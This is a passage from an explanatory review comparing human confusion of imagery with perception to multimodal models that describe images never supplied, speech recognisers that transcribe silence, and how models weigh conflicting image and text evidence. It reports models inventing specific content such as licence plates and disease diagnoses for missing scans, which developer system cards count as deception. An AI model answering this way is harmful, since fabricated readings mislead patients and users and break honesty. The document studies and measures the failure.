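The cause of the denial is unknown. The possible explanations listed in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* include memory loss, confusion and a problem involving a "visual monitor", a hypothetical mechanism that tracks whether a person can see. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours damage to the white matter of the parietal lobes, which would disconnect areas that normally communicate.

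People with Charles Bonnet syndrome and people with Anton syndrome both describe things that their eyes did not supply. Those with Charles Bonnet syndrome usually recognise that no input supports what they describe, while those with Anton syndrome do not. This suggests that generating plausible visual content and recognising that it lacks input are separate abilities. An AI model that describes a scan nobody attached looks more like a patient with Anton syndrome, at least from the outside.

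Comparing Charles Bonnet syndrome with Anton syndrome is limited because the patients differ in much more than insight. Charles Bonnet syndrome usually starts with an eye disease, whereas Anton syndrome involves brain damage that often extends beyond the visual areas. Case reports also leave it unclear whether people with Anton syndrome have visual experiences or only claim to. Someone could describe a room by guessing what rooms usually contain, without picturing anything.

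*The Generative Adversarial Brain* proposes that the brain needs a discriminator to separate reality from imagination. The idea comes from a machine-learning method in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *Beyond the reducing valve* also includes a discriminator, adding it to the classifier and generator that Suzuki's group used.

### Judging whether a pattern is real

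Psychologists call the ability to tell imagery from perception "reality monitoring", and they can study it in people with normal sight. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. Every participant mistook the pictures for their own imagery.

*Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) updated the experiment. Online volunteers looked at flickering noise, imagined a grating (a pattern of stripes) tilted left or right, and rated how vivid it was from 1 to 5. On the last of ten trials, a real grating faded in without warning until it was just about detectable, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or the opposite way. After rating their imagery, volunteers said whether a real grating had been on the screen. Each person had only one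 such trial, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

The researchers compared three accounts. Here, *X* is the signal from the screen, *V* is the imagined signal and α is the weight given to the screen signal.

| Account | Signal used to judge reality | Signal used to rate vividness | Prediction when the tilts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery and perception stay separate | *X* | *V* | No effect |
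| Imagery cancels the matching input | α*X* − *V* | *V* | Fewer people judge the grating real |
| Imagery and perception mix | *V* + α*X* | *V* + α*X* | More people judge it real, and they rate their imagery as more vivid |

Among the 272 volunteers in the analysis, 41% judged the grating real when it matched what they were imagining, compared with 25% when it did not. In the matching condition, those who judged it real rated the vividness of their imagery at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had imagined it. Both results support mixing, in which people seem to add the signals from imagery and perception together and judge the result real if it passes a threshold. The woman in the dark hallway made a similar mistake when she pictured the light switch and counted the picture as a glimpse.

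In a second experiment, the researchers showed no grating. Of 339 volunteers, 40 still reported one with the tilt they had imagined, and their vividness ratings were again higher (2.8 against 2.29). Some of the 40 may have been guessing, since the researchers had excluded another 23 people for reporting the wrong tilt.

The threshold is less certain. In their simulations, Dijkstra and Fleming set it at 2.5, the average vividness. At that threshold, about half of people would report a grating on a blank screen, but only 12% did, so real thresholds must usually be higher. They probably also vary from person to person. In the blank-screen experiment, people with more vivid imagery on earlier trials were more likely to report a grating, as the account predicts. But in the first experiment, people with more vivid imagery were more likely to dismiss a real matching grating as imagined. Perhaps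 people who are used to vivid imagery need a stronger signal to call something real.

Context may also shift the threshold. Hardly anyone in Perky's time expected a hidden projector, so her volunteers had good reason to attribute whatever they saw to imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming offer this as one explanation for why the effect she found has weakened over the past century, though they note that her sample was small.

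In a 2025 study in *Neuron*, Dijkstra's group looked for the threshold in the brain. According to Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?*, volunteers in a scanner looked at noise that could contain faint diagonal lines. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination* reports that the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, was active both when people saw something and when they imagined it, but that the level of activity differed between the two. Nakamura and Lau's commentary, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (2025), summarises the conclusion as a judgement that depends on signals in the fusiform gyrus, which higher brain regions monitor. Such scans can show that activity accompanies a judgement, but not that it causes one.

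### Knowing about the error afterwards

A person might mistake imagery for perception and still have doubts. To test this, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, asked volunteers to rate their confidence on every trial of a longer task. The volunteers now knew that a grating would appear on half the trials. In some blocks they imagined the grating they were trying to detect, and in others they imagined nothing.

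Imagining the grating made the 102 volunteers more willing to report seeing it, lowering their criterion from 0.22 to 0.01, with no clear change in sensitivity. They did not trust their "yes" answers less or their "no" answers more, as they should have if they had known about this effect. The amount of evidence they needed to feel sure shifted along with the amount they needed to say "yes". A repeat with 111 people gave the same result, and their confidence in "yes" answers rose a little.

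The researchers measured insight as the difference between the two confidence thresholds' distances from the criterion. Complete insight would have produced a difference of about 0.4 in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second. The estimates were −0.07 and −0.14, with upper limits of 0.22 and 0.15, so the data rule out complete insight but not insight about half as large.

When asked at the end of the second experiment, however, volunteers correctly said that imagining the same grating had made them more likely to report one. Their answers averaged 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect, but were unrelated to how much imagery had influenced each person or to their confidence during the task. People apparently worked out the general tendency but could not use it on individual trials.

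Charles Bonnet syndrome has a similar split. If strong signals seem real, that would help explain why most of the patients Suzuki's group interviewed found their hallucinations lifelike. But patients cannot rely on strength alone to recognize that the images are unreal. *Imagery* makes a related objection to any theory based only on vividness, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and can often summon or move a mental image in ways they cannot with a real thing. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, also conclude that no single cue is enough. Some images come to mind involuntarily, and people use deliberate control in ordinary perception when they pay attention, so the brain probably has to combine control with sensory detail and other cues.

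Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome can also use knowledge from outside vision to recognize a hallucination. They may know that their eyes are failing, that a figure in an elaborate costume is unlikely to be in the kitchen, and that nobody else can see it. Knowing that the syndrome exists also helps. Ricard (2009), in *Vision loss and visual hallucinations*, notes that patients who have never heard of it may believe they are developing dementia.

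## What multimodal models say when the image is missing

When a user forgets to attach a scan, a vision-language model's input contains no image at all, which is a clearer sign of missing visual input than a patient's knowledge that her eyes are failing. The models Asadi's group tested usually described an image anyway, like people with Anton syndrome.

### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, newspapers and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions to models through developer interfaces, with no image and no hint that one was missing. If a question could make sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

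GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Responses that did neither counted as mirages. On average, the models produced mirages over 60% of the time. They included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. Some newer versions had higher mirage rates than the versions they replaced.

The scoring rule is broad enough to count a refusal to read a scan on safety grounds as a mirage if the model didn't mention that the scan was missing. GPT-5 also judged its own responses along with the other models'. But the published examples leave little doubt that the behaviour is real. When asked about a licence plate without being given the image, Gemini-3-Pro gave the number as BYR 3342 and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked to estimate the size of a crowd in another missing image, it answered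 that there were exactly 98 people.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on how often models produced mirages. Evaluators often add an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, because it improves accuracy when there is an image. With such an instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' consumer apps flagged missing images more often than the developer interfaces did, probably because of extra safeguards. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

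### One question, many answers

Different models invented different answers to the same question. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed microscopic features that fitted its answer. When asked to identify an object in the sky, three models each gave a different answer (Saturn, Mars and the Moon). Gemini-3-Pro's answers also varied between settings, with a Spanish newspaper described at one and a Chinese newspaper at another.

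Such variety makes sense if each answer is a single draw from a broad prior. The question about the slide leaves dozens of tissues possible, so an honest reply would be that nobody could tell without the image. Each answer instead described one possibility in detail, as if the woman in the dark hallway had picked one of the many places the light switch might be and described seeing it there.

To measure this variety within one model, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a description and a final diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The most frequent diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. With 200 answers for each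 kind of image, the share for any one diagnosis should be accurate to within about seven percentage points, so this is a fairly direct measurement of the model's question-only prior.

The researchers consider the skew towards disease a bias. Whether it is one depends on how often such images show disease in practice, and they did not make that comparison. Textbooks and published case reports contain far more disease than a screening clinic sees, and a request for a "final diagnosis" makes "normal" a less natural reply. But even if its prior were accurate, the model should ask for the missing image. Every prompt in this test stated that one image was attached, so the results do not measure how often Gemini would invent a diagnosis for a user who forgot to attach the image.

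### High scores without pictures

To find out how often models are right without the image, Asadi and colleagues put the questions from six established benchmarks to four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) with and without the pictures or video, and calculated a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

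On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

This ratio overstates how much models can answer from the text alone, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that was right 70% of the time with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. On a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 was right 48% of the time without pictures and 76% with them, which gives a mirage score of 63%. Random guessing would get 25%, so GPT-5.1 beat guessing by 23 points without pictures and 51 points with them, a ratio of 45%.

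The researchers also write that, in every case, the models' accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their figures for Gemini-3-Pro seem to contradict this. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, it scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them. The text helped in both cases, but less than the images did.

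The prompts for most of these benchmarks required the model to choose an option, so the scores measure how much information the questions contain, not whether a model would report that the image was missing if allowed to.

The most extreme result came from a small language model that cannot process images. The researchers trained Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's private test questions, this "super-guesser" beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, which the radiologists had no chance to study. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data probably didn't include the questions.

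### Removing the questions that text can answer

B-Clean is the researchers' method for making existing benchmarks fairer. They give every model they want to compare the whole benchmark without images, delete each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They can also train a text-only model to find further questions to delete, but they skipped this optional step here.

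The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after the filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

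B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but far fewer questions may be answerable without the image. If three models chose at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. Asking every question several times and deleting only the ones that a model answers correctly more often than chance would remove fewer good questions.

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly from the text alone, so it would score zero if it ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers. The below-chance score therefore suggests that it still relied on the text for many of these questions, even when given the image.

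GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two of the benchmarks after the filtering. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers based on text had distorted the original rankings. But the new gaps are one or two points on about 500 questions, so chance could also explain them.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often remove the image and ask a model to guess, to find questions that can be answered without it. Asadi and colleagues checked this method by giving GPT-5.1 the questions from the same three benchmarks without images, under two sets of instructions. One was each benchmark's usual prompt, which refers to an image. The other added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason.

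Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt asked for a guess. In MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the usual prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects, lower in five and tied in two. If the added lines made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

An ideal observer would give the same answers under both prompts, because the question and options are the same and knowing that the image is missing doesn't help identify the correct option. GPT-5.1's answers change with the wording of the prompt, so removing the image doesn't isolate a single "question-only prior".

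The researchers suggest that the model works in two ways. It uses hidden patterns in the questions when a prompt implies that there is an image, but becomes more conservative when it has to guess and uses only the more obvious clues. This is possible, but the added lines changed several things at once. They required a written reason, which might favour whichever option is easiest to defend. They also contradicted the instruction to answer from the image, which was still in the prompt. The experiment covered one model and one wording, so it cannot separate these possibilities. Still, GPT-5.1 could answer more questions from text than it did when told to guess, which gives benchmark designers a good reason not to rely on explicit guessing.

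### Perceptual prior, false premise or familiar questions

*Mirage Probes* lists three things a model might rely on when it gives such answers: expectations drawn from text, regularities in datasets, and unsupported internal assumptions about an image. The third is closest to the predictive-processing account of human perception. On this view, the question leads the model to form an expectation of what the image would show, and the model then uses that expectation in place of the image. If so, the model's internal activity during a mirage about a chest X-ray should resemble its activity when given a real chest X-ray, and altering that activity should change the answer.

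Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference, as they did not look inside the models. The higher accuracy under the usual prompt is consistent with a perceptual prior, if something like imagining an X-ray helps a model retrieve what X-rays tend to show. But the vividness of the descriptions is poor evidence for such a prior, because the super-guesser had never processed an image and still wrote explanations comparable to those of the large multimodal models.

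A simpler explanation is that the models accept a false premise. The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" presupposes an X-ray and a fracture, and a model trained to be helpful may go along with both. If so, mirages should become more common when the prompt states more firmly that an image exists, and they did when the prompt included the line about attachments and the instruction to use visual evidence. Models should also invent the contents of missing files and failed web searches, which don't involve vision. This explains well why the models don't acknowledge that the image is missing, but not why GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude a heart.

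Regularities in the benchmarks can explain why so many answers were correct. If this explanation is right, accuracy without images should fall towards chance on new, private questions whose text contains no clues to the answer. The super-guesser's success supports the explanation, and so does the rise in Gemini-3-Pro's score without images when the prompt named the benchmark. But regularities cannot explain the mirages on Phantom-0, where there were no images and so no correct answers.

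These explanations are compatible, and modest versions of them can explain the existing results. The model draws the content of a mirage from what it learned from text, expresses no doubt because it accepts the premise that there is an image, and gets some answers right because the questions follow familiar patterns. The results so far don't require us to assume that the model has visual expectations in any stronger sense. A better experiment would use new questions and vary only what the prompt says about the image (attached, missing or not mentioned), without asking for a guess. It would record both the answer and whether the model acknowledged that the image was missing.

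### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported a test on CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, with all the charts removed. OpenAI's older model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, including images, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. In a similar test with broken web-browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. The false-premise explanation predicts this tendency of o3 to invent answers when its browser fails as well.

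It may seem strange that GPT-5 did so well on this test when the models in the Phantom-0 test, GPT-5 among them, averaged over 60%. Several differences could contribute:

- GPT-5's training included missing images, so OpenAI's test resembled its training more closely than Phantom-0 did.
- OpenAI's 9% is for GPT-5 with reasoning, whereas the Phantom-0 test also included versions with reasoning turned off or set low.
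- Questions about charts often ask for a precise value, and a model may find it easier to notice that it has no basis for a number than for a general description.
- OpenAI counted responses that a grader classified as deceptive, while the Phantom-0 rule counted any response that failed to mention a missing image or uncertainty.

OpenAI's results for its next models show how much the form of the question matters. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) separates prompts that demand a strict format, such as a single integer, from more lenient ones.

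| Model | Date of card | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 88.8% | 54% |

These rates measure how often the models attempted an answer when the chart was missing, so they may not be directly comparable with the August figures. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's high rate partly to the model following instructions more strictly, because it gave an integer when told to output only an integer. But even with lenient prompts, its rate was 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's. The strict prompts are also more worrying in practice, because software often requests answers in a fixed format, and a program that receives a number can't detect that the chart was missing.

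OpenAI classifies all of this as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Whether a mirage fits that definition depends on whether the model had detected that the image was missing, which the test doesn't measure. If the model had not, the response is mistaken but not deceptive.

Results on missing images are less complete for models from 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model invented content in response to 6.2% of 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the new model as less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs, but its section on honesty has no separate test of missing attachments. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra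 System Card* (2026), also from September, cover only disallowed requests. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 sought missing context on health questions much less than GPT-5.2 did, which may be a related weakness.

Academic tests in 2026 found high rates, though they defined mirages more broadly. In June, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reported mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples, which included blank and unrelated images. In October, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reported rates of 45% to 88% across ten models before any corrective training. Its samples included wrong images from the right domain, such as another scan of the same type. This is a harder test than a missing image, because a model can't tell that a chest X-ray belongs to someone else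 unless something in the question conflicts with the image.

### Words from silence

Speech recognisers make a similar error, which is easier to measure because the correct transcript of a recording with no speech is empty. Any text the recogniser produces is therefore made up.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues studied Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI. They first collected the phrases that Whisper tended to produce from sounds without speech. Then they took 80 recordings of about ten seconds each that Whisper transcribed correctly, and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. They searched the transcripts of the resulting 416,000 files for the same phrases. A smaller set of 960 files had silence instead of added sounds.

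*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of inputs without speech. The invented text typically consisted of subtitle-style phrases, repeated acknowledgements and markers for applause. The problem is rarer in more ordinary use. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found unsupported content in about 1% of transcripts, and roughly 38% of that content was potentially harmful or misleading. The rate was higher for recordings with long pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, so the errors affect people with aphasia more.

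A September follow-up, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), tested 1,810 clips without speech: 42 of room tone, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds. It reports that Whisper still often writes a sentence when there is nothing to transcribe. It also warns that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so the fault can spread to them.

Whisper's errors help test the false-premise explanation because Whisper transcribes audio without being asked a question. The task itself assumes that there is speech, but no wording implies that someone spoke. The subtitle-style phrases seem to reflect what transcripts usually contain, which suggests that a model can fall back on a learned prior without a misleading prompt.

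Unlike a missing image, a silent recording with clear room tone is good evidence, in this case that nobody is speaking, as silence was for the listener without earplugs. When Whisper transcribes a sentence from such a clip, it is therefore doing worse than falling back on a prior for lack of evidence, because its output contradicts the evidence it has.

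## How models weigh an image against text as each is degraded

Leaving out the image tests a model only when it has no visual evidence. If a model weighs evidence against expectation as the brain does according to predictive processing, its reliance on an image should fall gradually as the image gets worse. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) ran the most direct test of this so far in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They gave models an image and a short passage that supported different answers to the same question, then degraded each in steps.

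### A passage against a picture

Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 cases in which an image and a text passage conflict on the answer to a question. In one example, the question is what colour the sky is, and the photograph shows a clear blue sky while the passage describes it as overcast and grey. The cases come from three benchmarks, which cover scanned documents (DocVQA), everyday photographs (VQAv2) and real-world scenes (RealworldQA). The researchers used six levels of blur, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and six levels of word replacement, from an intact passage to one made up entirely of random words. Combining every level of blur with every level of word replacement gave 36 versions of each case.

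The researchers tested four small open-weight models. They measured each model's preference as the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's, so a positive number means the model preferred the passage's answer.

Blurring the image moved the models' preferences towards the passage, and scrambling the passage moved them towards the image. Most of these shifts were gradual. On scanned documents, however, even the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5 from the image's answer to the passage's, probably because small print becomes illegible first.

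A model could produce such curves by following whichever source is clearer or by blending the two, so the curves don't show how it arrives at its preference. If it usually follows the passage, the passage may contain stronger evidence, or the model may give text too much weight.

### The two-weight rule

To separate these possibilities, Barua and colleagues started from Bayes' rule. Write *A* for the passage's answer and *B* for the image's answer, and let *w*, *x* and *q* stand for the words of the passage, the image and the question. Suppose the passage and the image are independent sources, in the sense that errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other. An ideal observer's log-odds are then a sum of three terms:

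$$\log\frac{P(A\mid q,w,x)}{P(B\mid q,w,x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(A\mid q)}{P(B\mid q)}}_{\pi_0} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(w\mid A,q)}{P(w\mid B,q)}}_{e_t} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(x\mid A,q)}{P(x\mid B,q)}}_{e_v}$$

The first term, π₀, is the question-only prior. The other two are the evidence in the passage and the evidence in the image, which have to be calculated from simpler measurements. A model that receives only the question and the passage should have log-odds of π₀ + *e*ₜ, so subtracting π₀ gives the text evidence, *e*ₜ. Replacing the passage with the image gives the image evidence in the same way.

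A real model may count one source for more or less than it should. The researchers therefore multiply each source's evidence by an integration weight, β:

$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_t\,e_t + \beta_v\,e_v$$

Here *s* is the predicted log-odds when the model has both sources. For an ideal observer both weights are one.

An invented model gives text a weight of 0.6 and images a weight of 1.0. From the question alone, it leans slightly towards "grey", with a prior of +0.3. The passage contributes evidence of +4 and the photograph −2.5. The table shows how the model's preference changes as the sources get worse.

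| Condition | Text evidence | Image evidence | Log-odds with both | Probability of "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | +4 | −2.5 | +0.2 | 55% |
| Image blurred | +4 | −0.5 | +2.2 | 90% |
| Passage scrambled | +0.5 | −2.5 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Both degraded | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 52% |

When both sources are clear, this model slightly favours the passage's answer even though it gives the image more weight. If both weights had been 1.0, the probability of "grey" would have been 86%.

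### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues estimated the two weights separately for each model and benchmark, using only conditions in which at least one source was intact. They then used these weights to predict preferences on new questions with both sources degraded. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average preference.

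The table compares the rule with two simpler rules. The last two columns give ranges across the three benchmarks. A weight ratio below one means the model gave the image more weight than the passage.

| Model | R², following the more confident source | R², adding the evidence with equal weights of one | R², two-weight rule | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence, both clear |
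|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

The first rule performed poorly, which suggests that models blend the two sources rather than just pick the clearer one. More complicated rules hardly improved the fit. Letting the influence of the passage depend on the strength of the image evidence raised R² by at most 0.001, which supports treating the two as independent.

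The weights also applied to other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out part of each image instead of blurring it, and rewrote each passage so that it stayed fluent but gave less support to its answer. One passage about a skier first named the brand on the skis, then mentioned a traditional French maker instead, and finally gave no information about the brand. Weights estimated from blurred images and scrambled words predicted preferences in the new conditions almost as well as weights estimated from those conditions (within 0.021 in R²).

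Three larger models gave similar results, with R² between 0.76 and 0.87. However, the predictions are about probabilities rather than the answers users see. When the four original models reasoned about the conflict before choosing, their choice matched the sign of the measured log-odds in 75% to 82% of the cases where they chose consistently.

In fits to individual questions, every weight was below one, which suggests that models discount each source when they have both. Noise in the measured evidence pulls fitted weights towards zero, though, so some of this discount may be an artefact. In fits to the average preference in each condition, the image weights were close to one, but the text weights for Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V were still only 0.55 to 0.74. These two models seem to give the image nearly full weight and discount the passage.

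### Was it blind faith in text?

Earlier work had suggested that models rely too much on text, a tendency that Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) called "blind faith in text" in *Words or Vision*. They tested ten models on questions about images. For 3,000 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote a passage that supported a wrong answer. The prompt for the tested models included a warning that the text might contain errors. In conflicts over everyday photographs where a model followed either the image or the passage, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the passage 86% of the time, Claude Haiku 83%, GPT-4o 27% and Claude Sonnet 10%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%.

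A percentage of this kind mixes the strength of the evidence with the weight a model gives it. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) began to separate the two, using simple scenes in which they could make either the image or the text harder to interpret. For example, they hid a red square among distractors, or described its colour as that of a morpho butterfly's wings instead of writing "blue". They gave a model each source alone and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its answer, which is high when the model spreads probability over many words. In all six models they tested, the chance of following the text fell steadily as the model became more uncertain about the text relative to the image.

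Zhang and colleagues then looked for each model's balance point, the relative uncertainty at which it followed text and image equally often. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did because it was good at reading these particular images, but its balance point showed a weaker preference for vision.

Barua and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about models' reported reliance on text, using many of the same passages. For every model on every benchmark, text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as image evidence when both sources were clear. This is unsurprising, since the passage states its answer and the image needs interpreting. A model that weighted both sources equally would therefore tend to side with the passage. Qwen3.5 gave the image more weight on all three benchmarks, but on real-world scenes the passage still contributed nearly twice as much as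 the image to its preference.

That explains the behaviour but does not justify it, because text evidence in this sense measures how clearly a passage points a model to an answer, and a clear passage can be false. An ideal observer who has been warned about errors should discount even a perfectly clear statement. The difference between clarity and truth matters most when someone writes the text to deceive. Deng and colleagues asked models to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code, which a phishing site can fill with another company's name. With misleading code, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet stayed at about 90%.

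Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for text was only slightly lower when it was told to focus on the image (14.2%) than when it was told to focus on the text (16.8%). Phi-3.5 favored the text more when it came before the image, although the order of the evidence should make no difference to an ideal observer. Barua and colleagues always put the image first, so their weights might differ with the order reversed.

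### Blending or copying

A model's estimate of a position on a line can fall between the positions suggested by an image and a text, much as the woman reached halfway between where she usually reached and where she glimpsed the light switch. An answer such as "blue" can't fall between two sources, so any blending shows up only in the probabilities. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six models a picture of a marker on a ruled line and a sentence stating an interval that contained the marker. They blurred the marker or widened the interval in six steps each, and on some trials made the picture and sentence disagree slightly. They used each model's errors with one source alone to calculate how much weight an ideal observer would give the image.

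All six models gave the image more weight when they should have, but they adjusted too little. Qwen3-VL-32B came closest, with 82% of the ideal adjustment, while Phi-4-multimodal made only 11%. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval, so an average image weight of 0.3 could mean that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest, rather than blending the two each time. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made the image much harder to read, five models gave the image almost no weight, although it still contained some usable information.

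This is compatible with the two-weight rule, because a model that has to output a single number could weigh both sources sensibly when it assigns probabilities and still give one source's answer. But it limits the resemblance to human perception. When a bar looks one height and feels slightly taller or shorter, people judge its height to be somewhere in between. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) finds that strong multimodal models can combine cues efficiently, but that high accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

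How much a model relies on the image or the text may also depend on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested six open-weight models on two kinds of conflict and degraded either the image or the text. In the first, the image showed one written arithmetic problem and the text gave a different one. Five of the six models moved away from degraded text more than from degraded images. In the second, a chart disagreed with a written report. All six models moved away from a degraded chart more than from a degraded report, as did two stronger models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

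Under the two-weight rule, the shift away from a degraded source equals its weight multiplied by the evidence it has lost. The reversal must then come from a change in the weights or a difference in how much evidence was lost. Ghosh and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by adjusting for how far accuracy fell when a model had only the degraded source, and the reversal remained. But accuracy is a crude measure of evidence, because a source can lose much of its evidence before the most probable answer changes. The weights probably vary somewhat, since Qwen2.5-VL's ratio of text weight to image weight ranged from 1.06 on documents to 1.45 on photographs.

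### Does the model estimate precision?

The evidence in an image can shrink without any part of a vision-language model estimating how reliable the image is. As a photograph of a traffic light gets blurrier, for example, the encoder's vectors may come to resemble a red light and a green light about equally. The language model then has little basis for choosing either answer, even if no part of it has detected the blur. A model's weaker response to a degraded image is therefore not enough to show that it assigns precision to the image in the way the brain does in predictive processing.

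The same could be true of people, since the multiplication that Ernst and Banks proposed for sight and touch needs no separate estimate of reliability. Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the two-weight rule fits this simple account of human cue combination quite well. Predictive processing also claims that the brain has a separate, adjustable gain on its prediction errors.

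The integration weights look a little like such a gain, but they stayed nearly constant as blur reduced the image evidence. This doesn't rule out an internal estimate of image quality. If a model used one to scale down a blurred image in the same way with or without a passage, the measured image evidence would already include the effect.

The rule can also fit well when the model misjudges the evidence. Suppose a model confidently mistakes the grey smear in a badly blurred photograph for an overcast sky. Its image evidence would be strong but wrong, and the rule could still predict its preference perfectly. Testing whether a model's confidence falls as much as it should under blur requires a comparison with the correct answers.

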